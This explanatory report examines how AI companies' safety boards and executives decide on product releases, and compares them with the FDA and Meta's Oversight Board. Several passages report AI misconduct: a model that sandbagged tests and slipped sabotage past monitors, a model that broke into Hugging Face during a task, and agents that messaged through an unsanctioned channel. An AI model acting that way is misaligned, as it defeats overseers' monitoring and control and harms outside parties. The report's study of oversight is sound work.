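# Independent safety boards and whether companies release products that their safety staff reject

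## Who decides whether a product is released, and what does a safety board do?

A safety board is a standing body that reviews a company's products for the harm they could do. Aircraft makers, drug companies and, in the last few years, developers of artificial intelligence have appointed such boards, under names like committee, council, panel or advisory group. The boards depend on the company's safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce that harm, and who usually run the tests that a board reviews. After hearing from the staff and the board, an executive usually decides whether to release the product. Companies differ greatly in how far the executive must follow their advice.

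### From the end of training to launch

The release process is easier to study at AI companies because the larger ones publish their rules. These policies, usually called safety frameworks, set out the risks a company tests for and what it must do before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists what the frameworks tend to share, including set times for testing, conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight, though the details vary by company.

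OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and left enough documentation to trace most of the release decision. The rules for that decision come from the second version of the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI was looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, so some details may have changed since.

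OpenAI's process starts with testing. Its framework tracks three abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The abilities are helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two levels, High and the more severe Critical. Staff set warning scores beforehand, then run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the scores leave doubt, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

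Astra did so well on early hacking tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. A model at that level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI announced a pause in internal work on Astra on August 7, and the work was still on hold on August 18 while engineers moved it to more secure systems, Infosecurity Magazine reported. It is unclear how the company organised its testing staff that summer. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

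The test results then go into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a launch could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads both reports.

The group can recommend launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a more limited launch. OpenAI asks it to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Rejecting a launch outright is not a listed option, although finding the safeguards too weak amounts to recommending against launch for now.

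The group sends its recommendation to the chief executive, or to someone the chief executive has named, who makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster".

The chief executive answers to the directors. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the directors' Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. The committee therefore gets its briefing from the people whose decision it is reviewing. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by also promising the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams.

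The chief executive usually decides whether to release a product, though the directors can intervene. OpenAI's board may reverse a launch decision, but the company's 2025 framework doesn't require the board's consent, so a launch goes ahead unless the directors act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closer to requiring consent in special cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that the directors and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must give approval when Anthropic goes ahead partly on the basis of a marginal risk assessment, which estimates how much danger a model adds to what other companies' models already cause.

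OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. Test scores can't settle how to weigh Astra's better behaviour against the greater difficulty of monitoring it, so it matters who makes that judgement.

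### External release and internal use

A company can give different users access to different versions or abilities of a product. Shortly before Astra came out, OpenAI said that Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities would go first to a group of testers. Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. A safety objection can therefore lead to a narrower release without anyone having to approve or reject the whole model.

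An AI model can cause harm before it is sold, but many release rules assume otherwise and cover only external release (offering the product to customers), not internal use (running it inside the company). In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model that was trying to complete a task broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the model that carried it out was not running with those safeguards in place.

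OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and sets precautions for each. Research takes place in sealed-off computing environments. Internal deployment involves close monitoring and tests of alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend). For Astra, OpenAI made one alignment test "blocking", meaning that internal use could not begin until the model had undergone it. The company then restricted use for an initial period before giving more staff access.

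The written rules lag somewhat behind this. The 2025 framework covers internal use in particular cases, such as agents that go well beyond existing ability, or large-scale internal use of a model at the High level for hacking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, covers external release and only "in some cases" internal use, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. A company can truthfully claim that nothing reaches customers without a safety review while its engineers use the same model daily under lighter rules.

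### Three kinds of safety board

An internal safety committee consists of employees whom management appoints. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive or a delegate chooses the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and appoints its members for one-year terms. A board safety committee consists of directors, either of the company or of a body that controls it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. An outside advisory council consists of experts, neither employees nor directors, who advise the company at its request. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) brought together researchers in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction to advise on how chatbots affect their users' mental health.

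Internal committees, boards of directors and outside experts differ in what they know about a product and what they can do about it. Members of an internal committee see test results early and understand the product, but they work for the person who wants to launch it. Directors can overrule that person, but they have other jobs and learn most of what they know from briefings. Outside experts risk the least by speaking plainly, but they often see the least information and may have no authority over the decision. When OpenAI announced its council, it said that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make." The independence of any of these bodies depends on who appoints, pays and can remove its members.

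### Regulators and auditors

A regulator is a public authority that acts under law. A company cannot dissolve a regulator as it can its own advisory council, and a regulator can go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, treating the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Regulators can also influence a company through its safety board. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the oversight of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee a key part of their agreements with the company before they let it adopt a new business structure. The California agreement names only the attorney general and the committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter.

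An outside auditor examines a company's safety work and reports on whether it is sound, but has no vote on a launch. OpenAI's closest equivalent is a group of "embedded assessors" from four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). The company announced the group in November 2026, partly to honour the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The assessors get access to OpenAI's systems, including unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, and each organisation studies a set topic. Apollo, for example, studies whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The distinction between auditor and consultant is not always clear. ITPro notes that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers.

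### Why a company appoints a body that can embarrass it

Software companies consult outside experts partly because they need specialists, such as child psychologists and virologists, but employ few of them. OpenAI asked members of its well-being council which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seems to be in distress. The Safety Advisory Group may ask specialists in biological risk for independent opinions.

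Companies openly cite trust as another motive. OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that it wants the public, governments and rival firms to be able to trust that it keeps to the policy. It had a reputation to repair because critics had accused it of rushing products out to stay ahead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had left the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, apparently to make the committee more independent. Sometimes the pressure is more direct, as the agreements with California and Delaware show. A company negotiating with a regulator may find it easier to strengthen a board it already has than to accept a stricter rule from outside.

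The most interesting reason for a company to set up a safety board is to restrain its own later decisions. Executives know that in the last week before a launch, with a competitor about to release its own product, they will find good arguments for going ahead. Those arguments are harder to act on if the executives wrote a rule before they were under that pressure and have a committee to apply it.

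A safety rule constrains a company less if the company can easily change it. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The chief executive decides on amendments to the framework, as on launches, after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments behind Kolter's committee could be a really big deal if the directors take them seriously, or could be "just the words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

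### Two questions, one of them hard to count

Knowing whether safety staff can block a release, and how often companies go ahead despite their objections, would settle much of Calvin's doubt, at OpenAI or anywhere else. Reading rules, charters and laws can begin to answer the first question. The second requires a count of objections, most of which never become public.

The most obvious obstacle is secrecy. When O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or demand changes to one, Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. OpenAI documents its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees may request a summary. For a major launch, it commits to publishing the scope of the tests, their results and its reasons for going ahead, but it may redact these. According to GovAI, Anthropic goes somewhat further,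 with risk reports that let the company signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

Outside assessors who might hear of objections also face limits. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

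Even if the records were open, it would be unclear what to count as an objection. An engineer's worried message, a request for another week of testing and a formal finding that safeguards are too weak are all objections of a sort. Many lead to a fix or a narrower launch without anyone overruling the objector. Unless people agree on the total number of objections, nobody can calculate what share the company rejected.

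The cases that become public are probably not typical either. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with breaking the story, and OpenAI's head of safety systems then said on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A company has much more reason to confirm a delay like this than to confirm that it heard the same concerns and launched anyway. Cases of the second kind tend to become public only when someone resigns, leaks or sues, or when an accident brings in investigators.

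## How is an independent safety board set up?

A safety board's power to press an objection depends largely on choices the company made when it set the board up. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) groups these choices under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. It defines an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, but it focuses on accidents and misuse that could injure large numbers of people, so most of its analysis also applies to safety boards. That analysis is based on general principles of corporate governance and a handful of real boards, not on data about which designs prevented harm.

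### What the board is for

A company can ask a board to advise its directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, check how well the company manages risk in general, interpret its published principles or hear from whistleblowers. Some boards do several of these jobs.

A board that oversees releases reviews a product while the company can still hold it back. Its members need enough expertise to understand the test results and enough time to read them before launch. A board that advises the directors can address a wider range of issues. For example, it can argue against a partnership with the military or warn that a new investor will care more about profit than safety. But it usually can't force the directors to act, so it achieves little if they mainly care about money or prestige.

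If a board helps to assess risks, other teams may check less carefully because they expect it to catch what they miss. This is dangerous when the board has time only for a quick look. A board could also help whistleblowers, such as an engineer whose research lead threatens dismissal for speaking up about a severe flaw. It could take the matter straight to the directors, but only if employees know that it offers this help and trust it to protect them.

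### Inside the company or outside it

A board of employees is well informed, but senior management can disband it, its members have little protection if they argue for something unwelcome, and it has almost no way to make its decisions legally binding.

An outside board can be a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company. The contract can make the board's decisions binding, at least in the sense that the company would be liable for ignoring them. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept such an arrangement. In 2023, they knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts on Facebook and Instagram stay up. Meta funds a trust, which funds a limited liability company that contracts with the board's members. The board is not completely separate from Meta, because Meta appoints the trustees.

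### Members, and how Google's council ended

In 2019 Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, before it had given any advice, because of objections to its membership. The council had eight outside members, who were to meet four times a year and publish a report on their discussions. Two of the choices prompted petitions inside the company, mainly against Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose positions on transgender rights angered many employees. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he was resigning in protest at how Google had set up the council.

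Schuett and colleagues conclude that whoever picks the first members needs time and expertise, and that a special formation committee will often do it better than the directors. Meta used one for its Oversight Board. A formation committee might have foreseen employees' objections to a member of Google's council, but it would not have protected members from being removed for their opinions. If Google had dropped the member because employees disliked her opinions, the other seven would have learned that their seats depended on staying popular. Schuett and colleagues want removal to require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never to be based on the substance of a member's decisions. Google's council had no such protection, because Google could close it.

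Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at had 10 to 20 members. Smaller boards reach agreement more easily, but one member's conflict of interest has more influence on their decisions. None of the outside boards seemed to require full-time work, and some took very little time. Members who meet a few times a year can comment on a policy, but they can't thoroughly review several hundred pages of test results in the week before a launch.

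### Votes and meetings

Voting rules can change the outcome. On a board of ten, a majority of all members means six votes, but if the board counts only the members present and seven attend, four votes are enough. Meta's Oversight Board counts those present. A high threshold makes it harder for a board to decide anything. If a divided board can't reach the threshold, a launch that needs its approval is stopped, while a launch that proceeds unless the board objects goes ahead.

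The board also needs a way to meet without the company's request. Otherwise, it can't respond to an emergency that the company would prefer to handle quietly. Scheduled meetings may come too late. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and delayed its successor in the same month, so a council that met four times a year, as Google planned for its own, could have missed both decisions.

### Six tests of independence

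The remaining design choice is the board's resources, meaning its money, information and access to outside experts. These determine how much work a board can do and affect whether it can work independently. Companies often call a board independent without specifying in what respect. A board can be independent in some respects but not others, so it is more useful to ask six separate questions: who appoints the members, who can remove them, who pays them, what they own in the company or earn from it, whether they have their own staff and lawyers, and whether they see raw results or only management's briefing.

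Board members need to please whoever appoints them and can remove them. Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members, because the company could otherwise gradually change the board's direction. But a badly chosen first group will go on choosing people like themselves. When terms are short, whoever renews them can in effect remove members by not reappointing them. Management appoints the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors also serve for one year, but their fellow trustees choose them.

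Board members usually have to be paid, since few qualified people will do demanding work for free. How the money reaches them matters, because a company that funds a board directly can threaten to stop. Meta reduced this risk by paying several years of funding in advance into the trust that supports its Oversight Board, which had a budget of $20 million a year. Even so, members reportedly earned six-figure sums for part-time work, which gave them a strong financial reason to keep their seats.

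Members can also have a financial interest in the company apart from their board pay. They may own its shares, run a business that buys from it, or hope for a job there. Disclosure rules usually deal with share ownership better than with hopes of a future job.

A board with its own staff and lawyers can investigate its doubts. Part-time members without staff depend on the company's employees to answer their questions. Axon, the maker of Tasers, avoided this by having an outside group, the Policing Project, do research and draft reports for its ethics board. A lawyer who doesn't work for the company is useful when the board and the company disagree about what the board may demand.

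The information that board members receive is the hardest thing to check from outside. Management can withhold information, bury it in a long document, or mislead unintentionally by putting the reassuring results first. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that boards combine several sources, including contacts among employees, internal auditors and outside reviewers. They warn that whistleblowers' accounts may be too negative, just as management's may be too positive.

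The tests are hard to meet together, because the people who see the most are usually the easiest to dismiss. Meta's Oversight Board does fairly well on pay and appointments, and its members can serve up to three terms of three years, but it rules on posts rather than products. Companies probably find it easier to give a board independence when an unfavorable ruling means restoring a photograph than when it means shelving a product.

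### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI reorganised this committee in 2024, it named four members, none of them employees: Zico Kolter as chair; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined in September 2026.

The committee's position is strong on paper because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which alone appoints the company's directors. But the Foundation has mostly appointed its own directors to the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, pointed out that Kolter was the only nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. If the committee clashed with the company, it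 would need support from directors, most of whom also help to run the company. A board can also normally change who sits on its committees.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware reduce this conflict somewhat. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders. Someone who sits on both boards should therefore reach the same decision on each. However, the rule covers only "safety and security" issues, and OpenAI has not publicly described how it interprets that phrase. A legal duty also does little to overcome people's ordinary reluctance to reverse a plan they have already approved at another meeting.

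The agreements also required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director besides Kolter sit only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY in July 2026. Both men joined both boards, so neither met the requirement. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI's website profiles Nubank and BNY as customers, which may create conflicts of interest. The company's board decides for itself whether such a tie compromises a director's independence.

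Christiano appears to be the required second nonprofit-only director. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the safety committee, but would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. It linked the appointment to its commitments to the two attorneys general, but did not explicitly say that he filled this role. If he does, OpenAI met the deadline several weeks early.

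Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants an uncritical committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021.

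Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal applies to his government work and doesn't limit what he can do on the committee. It prevents an OpenAI director from influencing how the government assesses OpenAI or its competitors.

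A director who sits on only one board can still have a financial interest in the company's success. The Foundation holds a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, meant to fund its charitable work. A director who helps to delay a profitable model may therefore make the Foundation poorer, at least for a while.

The committee looks weakest on staffing. The agreements oblige the company to give the nonprofit the resources and people it reasonably needs, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone was dedicated, full-time or otherwise, to supporting the nonprofit's oversight of the company. The nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but it still had no chief executive. The campaign also asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. OpenAI may well have assigned people to the committee without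 announcing it, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that the committee lacks staff.

According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have, and around 700 took part in the Hugging Face attack. A handful of part-time directors can't read that many records, so they need either their own analysts or a summary from the people who were running the agents. OpenAI said its safety committee would oversee the investigation, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. The committee can request more information, and Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had done so many times before a final review.

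### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Schuett and colleagues also raised the possibility that a company might let its ethics board appoint some of its directors. Anthropic had already written an early version of that idea into its investment documents in 2021. The resulting Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors, who oversee management, but it doesn't review products itself.

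According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected their successors since. Christiano was one of the original five, which suggests that the pool of qualified people is small. By October 2026, the only original trustee still serving was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty.

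Trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Bernanke joined, so they pass the ownership test more clearly than most directors do. But that test does not cover the prospect of a job at the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust. In August he gave up his seat, which is now empty, to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee, but a trustee who may later want to work at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its management.

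Anthropic called the trust an experiment and gave stockholders a "failsafe" that lets a sufficiently large supermajority change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. The detailed terms were not public in the weeks before Anthropic filed to list its shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report published in German, described the trust's governing terms as undisclosed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found no way to override the trust in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that the override mechanism must be in the trust's own unpublished agreement. The certificate also refers to an unpublished voting agreement, which could conceivably bind the trust to choose directors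 in certain ways.

The trust's access to information has improved. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its safety framework to require regular briefings for the trustees (Anthropic, 2026). Management still gives these briefings, but the trustees no longer have to rely on them alone. They can now ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers.

The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. In early October, according to loops, one of those four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, so the trust's directors had no majority. Two of the stockholders' directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If the board ties, the chief executive normally has the deciding vote.

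Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trust keeps its right to elect a majority of directors, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside shareholders will therefore have little influence over either group of directors. This protects the founders, and it protects the trust's choices from investors who might want faster releases.

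*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing published by The Standard, names Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as members of the board's safety and risk committee. Both hold seats that the trust fills. The nominating and governance committee is less independent. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules and doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, so a trust designed to be independent of management has made it easier for a manager to help pick directors.

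## What is the difference between advisory and binding authority?

A safety board with advisory authority gives an opinion that the decision-maker may reject, while one with binding authority either makes the decision itself or can withhold an approval that the release needs. An advisory board may therefore be unable to stop a launch even if it has independent members, its own staff and full access to test results. An override occurs when someone higher up goes ahead despite a safety objection.

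Many boards have powers between giving advice and making the final decision, and a hypothetical example shows how much these powers differ. A company plans to release an AI model on Thursday. On Tuesday, its testers find that a filter meant to block requests for help making a dangerous virus lets through 6% of them, above the company's limit of 1%. The safety board wants to delay the launch by three weeks so engineers can fix the filter. The chief executive thinks the danger is small and knows a competitor is about to launch.

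### From a right to be heard to the last word

If a company only has to consult its safety board, the chief executive can hear the board's objection and launch the product anyway. That may mean an awkward conversation, but the board can't stop the launch. The company can also go ahead if the board hasn't replied by the launch date, because it only promised to ask for the board's opinion.

An advisory board's objection carries a little more weight if it is recorded in a launch file that also names whoever decided to proceed. The chief executive can still override the board without anyone else's approval. But if someone later uses the model to make a virus, directors, investigators or a court may read the file, so the override could have serious consequences years afterwards. Board members also have a reason to speak up, since a file without an objection would suggest that they agreed.

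The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, keeps a record of disagreements among its own staff. It has to publish its reviews of a new drug 30 days after approving it. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers the files on 174 novel drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. At least one disagreement appeared in 42 files, and in 12 the reviewers or their managers disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all. The FDA attached a further requirement, such as a follow-up study or a plan for managing risks, to 11 of those 12 approvals. The objectors may have helped to bring about those requirements, but the study did not compare these drugs with ones that nobody opposed, and it could not count unrecorded objections.

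A company that must answer the objection in writing faces the consequences of an override sooner. The chief executive can still launch on Thursday but must first explain to outsiders why 6 in 100 is acceptable when the company had promised 1 in 100. Some medical trials work this way. The protocol for a Dutch trial in teenagers with inflammatory bowel disease, *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, requires a sponsor that does not fully follow its safety monitors' advice to send that advice to the medical ethics committee, with its reasons. The value of such a rule depends on who reads the answer. An ethics committee can act on what it learns, whereas a member of the public reading a company's website can only complain. The rule also has no effect if the monitors give no advice.

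A board with the power to delay could hold the launch for a fixed time, say two weeks. To launch sooner, the chief executive would need the directors to lift the hold, and they might not want to be on record as doing so. Once the two weeks are over, the company can launch even if the filter still fails the test, so a delay helps most when engineers can fix the problem quickly. The board also has to act by Thursday, or the launch goes ahead. The bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board, as Schuett and colleagues quote them, require at least two days' notice for a remote meeting, except in an imminent emergency, and eight weeks' for a meeting in person. Under the same rule, a safety board that heard of the failed test on Tuesday might not meet until launch day.

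Under a required approval, a company can't release a product until a named person or body agrees. If the board hasn't met by the planned release date, the release has to wait. The chief executive has to persuade the board or find a way around it. Depending on the rules, the directors might overrule the board, replace its members or amend the policy, unless the requirement comes from a law that the company can't amend. Schuett and colleagues mention a contract that would let directors override a board only with the same voting majority the board had. If eight of ten board members refused, 80% of the directors would have to vote to launch. The company may find it easier to describe the release as a preview or a test, if the rule doesn't cover those.

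A board has the most power when nobody above it can reverse its decisions. After such a decision, the chief executive can fix the filter, wait, or break the agreement. The contract with an outside board only makes the company liable for ignoring the board, so the company might go ahead if it expects to earn more than it would pay in damages. The board could then publicise the breach, and employees might resign over it. A board with this power also needs someone to correct its mistakes, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central organisation could oversee the ethics boards of several companies.

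### Formal and real authority

A board's powers on paper only roughly indicate how much it decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A person with formal authority can lack real authority when they know much less than the person making the proposal.

Their economic model has a superior, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who proposes projects. For present purposes, the superior can be a safety committee with a veto and the subordinate the managers who want to launch. At first neither knows which projects are good. The committee finds out with probability E and the managers with probability e, and each can raise its own chances by working harder. If the committee finds out, it picks the project it likes best, which is worth B to it.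 If only the managers find out, they propose their own favourite, and the committee approves it without being able to judge it. That project is worth αB to the committee on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the managers' choice suits the committee. If nobody finds out, nothing happens. Before the cost of its own work, the committee can therefore expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

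The second half of the formula covers the cases in which the managers have real authority. Suppose the committee can veto any project, and learns enough to judge for itself 10% of the time, while the managers do so 90% of the time. The committee then makes its own choice in 10% of cases and approves what the managers propose in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). In the remaining 9%, there is no project.

The committee has less reason to investigate if it trusts the managers. It can expect eαB without its own investigation and B if it learns the truth, so learning the truth is worth (1 − eα)B. When e is 0.9, that is 0.19B if the two sides agree closely (α = 0.9) and 0.73B if they agree little (α = 0.3). A committee that gets on well with management can sensibly decide not to check much, but this becomes a problem if its trust is misplaced. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior with many subordinates can pay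 less attention to each, so a committee that reviews every product may have little real control over any of them.

Approving proposals in this model makes sense only because an unexamined proposal is, on average, better than nothing. A safety committee might reasonably believe the opposite about a powerful AI model, since one disastrous launch could outweigh the benefits of many ordinary ones. Such a committee would refuse any proposal it didn't understand, so managers would have to inform it properly to launch anything. A veto can therefore make up for a lack of information, but only if members are willing to refuse a launch just because they don't know enough.

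Such a refusal is harder when time is short. In another version of the model, the superior starts to investigate only after receiving a proposal, and every day of waiting is a day without the product. Leaving out interest, a further day of checking is worthwhile if

h × (1 − α) × (days left before the product is obsolete) > α,

where h is the chance of learning the truth that day. The right-hand side is what a day's delay costs, and the left-hand side is the expected gain from replacing the proposal with something better for the rest of the product's life. With α at 0.8 and 180 days left, the committee needs a daily chance of just over 2% to justify waiting. With 30 days left it needs more than 13%. Companies that replace their models every few months therefore have a commercial reason to review each one quickly. The formula counts only profit, however, and a committee that also counted the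 harm from a bad launch would wait longer.

Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who take no interest in the annual report until they receive it, and then usually have to approve it because they are short of time. A safety board that hears of a failed test two days before launch is in much the same position.

Giving a committee a veto can also reduce what it learns. Suppose the managers could share information that would help the committee investigate. If the committee then learns the truth, it chooses its own favourite project, which is worth a fraction β as much to the managers as their own favourite. If it stays ignorant, the managers get their favourite whenever they have found it, which happens with probability e. So they gain from sharing the information only if β is greater than e. Managers who usually know what they want, and who expect the committee to want something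 quite different, do best to keep quiet. If the managers had the right to decide, they could share the information without risking being overruled.

A company that gives its advisory board a veto may find that the board is told less than before, unless the board also gets direct access to test results. The problem is smaller when the board and the people who report to it want similar things. In some versions of the model, a superior with the right to decide is then told more than an adviser would be.

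### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The model also allows for the reverse case, in which an adviser has no formal power but the decision-maker nearly always takes its advice. The FDA's advisory committees might be an example. They consist mostly of outside medical and scientific experts, who discuss a drug in public and usually vote on it. The vote isn't binding, but going against it can be embarrassing. The FDA drew heavy criticism when it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it.

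Two studies counted how often the FDA departs from these votes. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA acted against 22% of the recommendations. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng et al., 2023) covered only human drug committees. It compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's actions through November 2022 and found that the agency had departed from 36 (12%).

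The studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is more cautious than its advisers. Brennan (2019) reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that the FDA was stricter than the committee in 62 of Zhang and colleagues' cases and more lenient in 21. But Daval and colleagues found that the FDA approved new drugs after a negative vote more often than it rejected them after a positive one.

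Much of the difference comes from when the researchers checked. Zhang and colleagues looked one year after the vote, when some drugs that the committees had supported were still waiting for approval. Daval and colleagues found the same pattern at one year, when the FDA had not yet approved 22 of the 149 new drugs that had won a vote and had approved 8 of the 66 that had lost one. After they excluded votes that a later vote replaced, only 5 of 147 supported drugs remained unapproved by November 2022, while 20 of 60 opposed drugs had reached the market.

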